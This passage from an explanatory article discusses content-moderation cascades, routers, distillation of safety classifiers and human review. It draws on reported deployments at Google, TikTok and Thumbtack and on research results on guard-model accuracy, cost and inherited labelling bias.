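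A problematic text that the first detector drops is missed, because the second detector never receives it. Improving the second detector doesn't help, and the operator gets no sign of the miss. The only way to find these texts is to check a sample of what the first detector dropped. In the example, 5 of the 9,500 dropped texts are problematic, so a person would have to read about 1,900 to find one. Running the second detector on a random 1% of the dropped texts would add only about one unit to the average cost, and a person could then check whatever it flagged.

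### Choosing which texts to pass on

In some cascades, the faster detector classifies a text as safe or unsafe whenever it is confident, and passes on only the uncertain texts. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested this method with an encoder of 147 million parameters (a different model from GLiGuard, despite the similar name) and YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives F1 on generated responses in several languages. The times are estimates from the cost formula, based on the speeds Minko and colleagues measured for single texts.

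| Detector | Texts sent to the large model | F1 | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 49.1 | 20 ms |
| Cascade, encoder decides if 95% confident | 35% | 65.0 | 38 ms |
| Cascade, encoder decides if 99% confident | 58% | 70.2 | 50 ms |
| Large model alone | 100% | 79.2 | 51 ms |

The stricter cascade takes almost as long as the large model alone and scores nine points lower. A cascade saves money or time only if p is below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 61% here. The saving could be much larger on a busy server, where batching makes the encoder much faster. But accuracy would still be lower, because the encoder was sometimes wrong even when it was more than 99% confident.

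A small model's confidence, even when well calibrated, doesn't show whether a larger model would do better on a given text. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a router to identify texts that a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard gets wrong and an 8-billion-parameter guard gets right. The router is a small network that takes the smaller guard's internal vectors as input. On one test set of responses, the small guard had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect router would have reached 0.81 while using the large model on 5% of the texts. The trained router was far from perfect. Its F1 at identifying the texts to send to the large model averaged 0.50 over six test sets, compared with 0.35 for a rule based on the small model's uncertainty.

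A perfect router beats both models because each is right on some texts that the other gets wrong. Real cascades can benefit from this too. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at TikTok in which a fine-tuned classifier labels videos and passes those it is unsure about to a language model that can look up past cases and zoom in on parts of the picture. On sexually suggestive videos, the F1 was 62 for the classifier, 77 for the language model and 81 for the combination. The combination also did best on clickbait and poor-quality videos.

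### Google's ad-review system

The cascade is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, in which a cheap step quickly rejected most of the negatives. Google later applied the idea to language-model reviews of advertisements, as Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*. They tested the system on image ads under a policy that restricts nudity and other sexual content:

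1. Software selects images that resemble known violations, come from accounts with past violations or get a high score from an older classifier.
2. It removes duplicates, inactive ads and images that already have a label.
3. It groups similar images into clusters and chooses one from each.
4. A language model that can read images judges the chosen ones, using a prompt that policy experts wrote and software then tuned.
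5. The software gives the same verdict to images similar enough to count as near-duplicates, including new ones that arrive later.
6. The labelled images help to select candidates for the next round.

The system started with 400 million images from 30 days and sent about 400,000, or 0.1%, to the language model. Spreading the verdicts doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The system labelled roughly twice as many images as an older type of classifier, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of ads that broke the policy. Qiao and colleagues give no absolute precision or recall, so it is unclear how many violations the selection steps missed.

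Copying a verdict also copies any mistake in it. Spreading doubled the number of violation labels, so a wrong "violation" verdict would mislabel about two ads on average. A chatbot operator could use the same method for near-identical replies to a common question, but would need a very strict similarity test because embeddings barely reflect small factual differences.

### Later deployments

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler cascade that TikTok used to decide which videos to act on. A detector that needs little compute compares each new video's embedding with those of known high-risk videos and drops 97.5% of the traffic. A fine-tuned model based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral evaluates the rest. In a live trial on 12 kinds of violation, the number of automatic actions rose by 41% on average and precision improved by 19%.

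The system reportedly used 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on everything. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because running the large model on 2.5% of the traffic should take at least 2.5% as much. The 50,000 test videos had all been passed on by the first detector, so the test could not measure what that detector had dropped. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations.

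Thumbtack, an American marketplace for home services, uses a cascade to moderate text messages. ZenML's *Fine-tuned LLM for Message Content Moderation and Trust & Safety* (2024) reports that Thumbtack's older neural network passes about 20% of messages to a fine-tuned language model. Precision is 3.7 times that of the previous system, and recall is 1.5 times. Recall could rise because Thumbtack changed the old network's threshold when that network stopped making final decisions. The summary gives only these ratios, so the new system's actual error rates are unknown. OpenAI also runs small classifiers ahead of its reasoning model.

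### Distillation

Distillation moves the large model's work to the training stage. The large model, often called the teacher, labels a big collection of texts, and a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. If the large model gives a probability q that a text is problematic and the small model gives s, the training loss for that text can be

−q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s)

This is lowest when s = q, so the small model can learn that a text with a q of 0.6 is borderline, which a plain "problematic" label would hide.

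Google used distillation to detect search ads that become offensive when paired with a particular query. In *Enhancing User Safety* (2026), Kumar, Xi and colleagues give the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone searching for a graduation dress for an eight-year-old. The system handles about 100 billion pairs of queries and ads a day and has to judge each within milliseconds, which rules out a large model. Offensive pairs are also so rare that human labels alone had produced a weak classifier. Google's solution had four steps:

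1. People labelled pairs of queries and ads. Google combined conflicting labels by majority vote and kept only those from raters who did well on test cases with clear answers. Experts reviewed labels that looked wrong.
2. Software started from the ads people had labelled offensive, found similar ones and used them to collect borderline pairs.
3. Engineers fine-tuned a large encoder based on Gemini, using several thousand human-labelled pairs from this collection.
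4. The large encoder labelled billions of pairs, and a small network learned only from those labels.

On a human-labelled test set, the small network more than doubled the old classifier's area under the precision–recall curve, a measure much like average precision. The maximum is 1, so the old classifier must have scored below 0.5. In a live trial, the small network reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% without raising the false positive rate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the new network also had a different design and far more training examples.

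A separate Gemini model judged the results of the live trial. Kumar and colleagues made it larger than the labelling model and gave it a different design so that the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes. When the judging model disagreed with experts on difficult cases, a panel sided with the model more often. The two models may still share some errors because they belong to the same family, so the test on human labels is important independent evidence.

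### Errors that the small model inherits

A small model trained on a large model's labels can average out some of the large model's random mistakes, but it learns the systematic ones, as it would with human labels. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) makes this distinction for student–teacher training in general.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, systematically over-flags comments containing the word "you" as toxic. In a set of 1.25 million news comments, Haiku flagged 12% of the comments that crowd raters considered non-toxic and that didn't contain "you", but 51% of the non-toxic comments that used it four or more times. Individual human raters flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. All seven language models in the study had some version of this bias. Haiku also showed it on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussions but not in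 chatbot dialogues, so a detector for chatbot replies may not inherit it.

An operator can't detect such an error with a test set labelled by the large model. Suppose a small model has copied Haiku perfectly and the test includes 100 harmless comments full of "you". The small model raises 51 false alarms according to the crowd's labels, but none of them count as mistakes when Haiku's labels are the standard. Even with human labels, the operator has to measure the false positive rate on such comments separately, as with dialects.

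For this reason, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) kept their large model away from the test data in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 user prompts and trained several small models on the labeled prompts. Their test set had 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
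|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (large model) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT, distilled | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The distilled Qwen model nearly matched a model 16 times its size. DistilBERT caught more harmful prompts than Llama Guard but also raised twice as many false alarms. DistilBERT took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary desktop processor.

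Before training, Cruz Filho and colleagues found two systematic errors in Llama Guard's labels. It often failed to flag personal information, and it labelled some prompts safe although they came from collections of deliberately harmful requests. The researchers corrected or removed those labels, but other errors remained. Every model they tested was poor at recognising harmful advice. That category may be badly defined, since its boundaries with harmless advice and crime were unclear. The test labels came from existing benchmarks. The researchers converted the benchmarks' categories to their own but didn't check the conversion against new human judgements.

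### Where human review fits

People can't check every text, but they can check uncertain texts, flags with serious consequences, appeals and random samples of what the detectors passed. At the earlier figure of 50 cents a review, sending 2% of texts to reviewers costs $10,000 per million texts, more than any of the prompted detectors in the break-even example. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly clear 10% of the correct flags in the cascade example, its recall falls from 0.855 to 0.77.

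At TikTok, people label the videos the model is uncertain about and spot-check those it is confident about. The resulting labels are used to train the detectors that screen new videos, and a model's label alone doesn't lead to enforcement. Chen and colleagues report that this process reduced human labelling by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions.

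The financial savings are less certain. A label from a model on TikTok's own hardware costs 6.8% as much as a human label, and one from a commercial model costs 34% to 51% as much. The published savings match a calculation that counts the model's cost only for videos where it replaces a person. If the model has to examine every video to find the uncertain ones, the saving on sexually suggestive content falls from 25% to about 20% with the model on TikTok's hardware, and a commercial model would cost more than using people alone.

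Reviewers' decisions can be used as training labels or as examples in prompts. TikTok trains on corrections made after appeals. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* that retrieving relevant examples for a language model let Google enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days.

These labels are a biased sample, however. Reviewers mostly see texts that a detector scored as suspicious, and people are much more likely to appeal a wrong flag than to report a text that should have been flagged. A detector retrained only on successful appeals would become more lenient without learning anything about its misses. Adding reviewed samples of passed texts and expert labels for texts near the decision boundary helps correct this bias. The operator also has to keep some randomly chosen decisions out of training to have an independent test set after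 each round.
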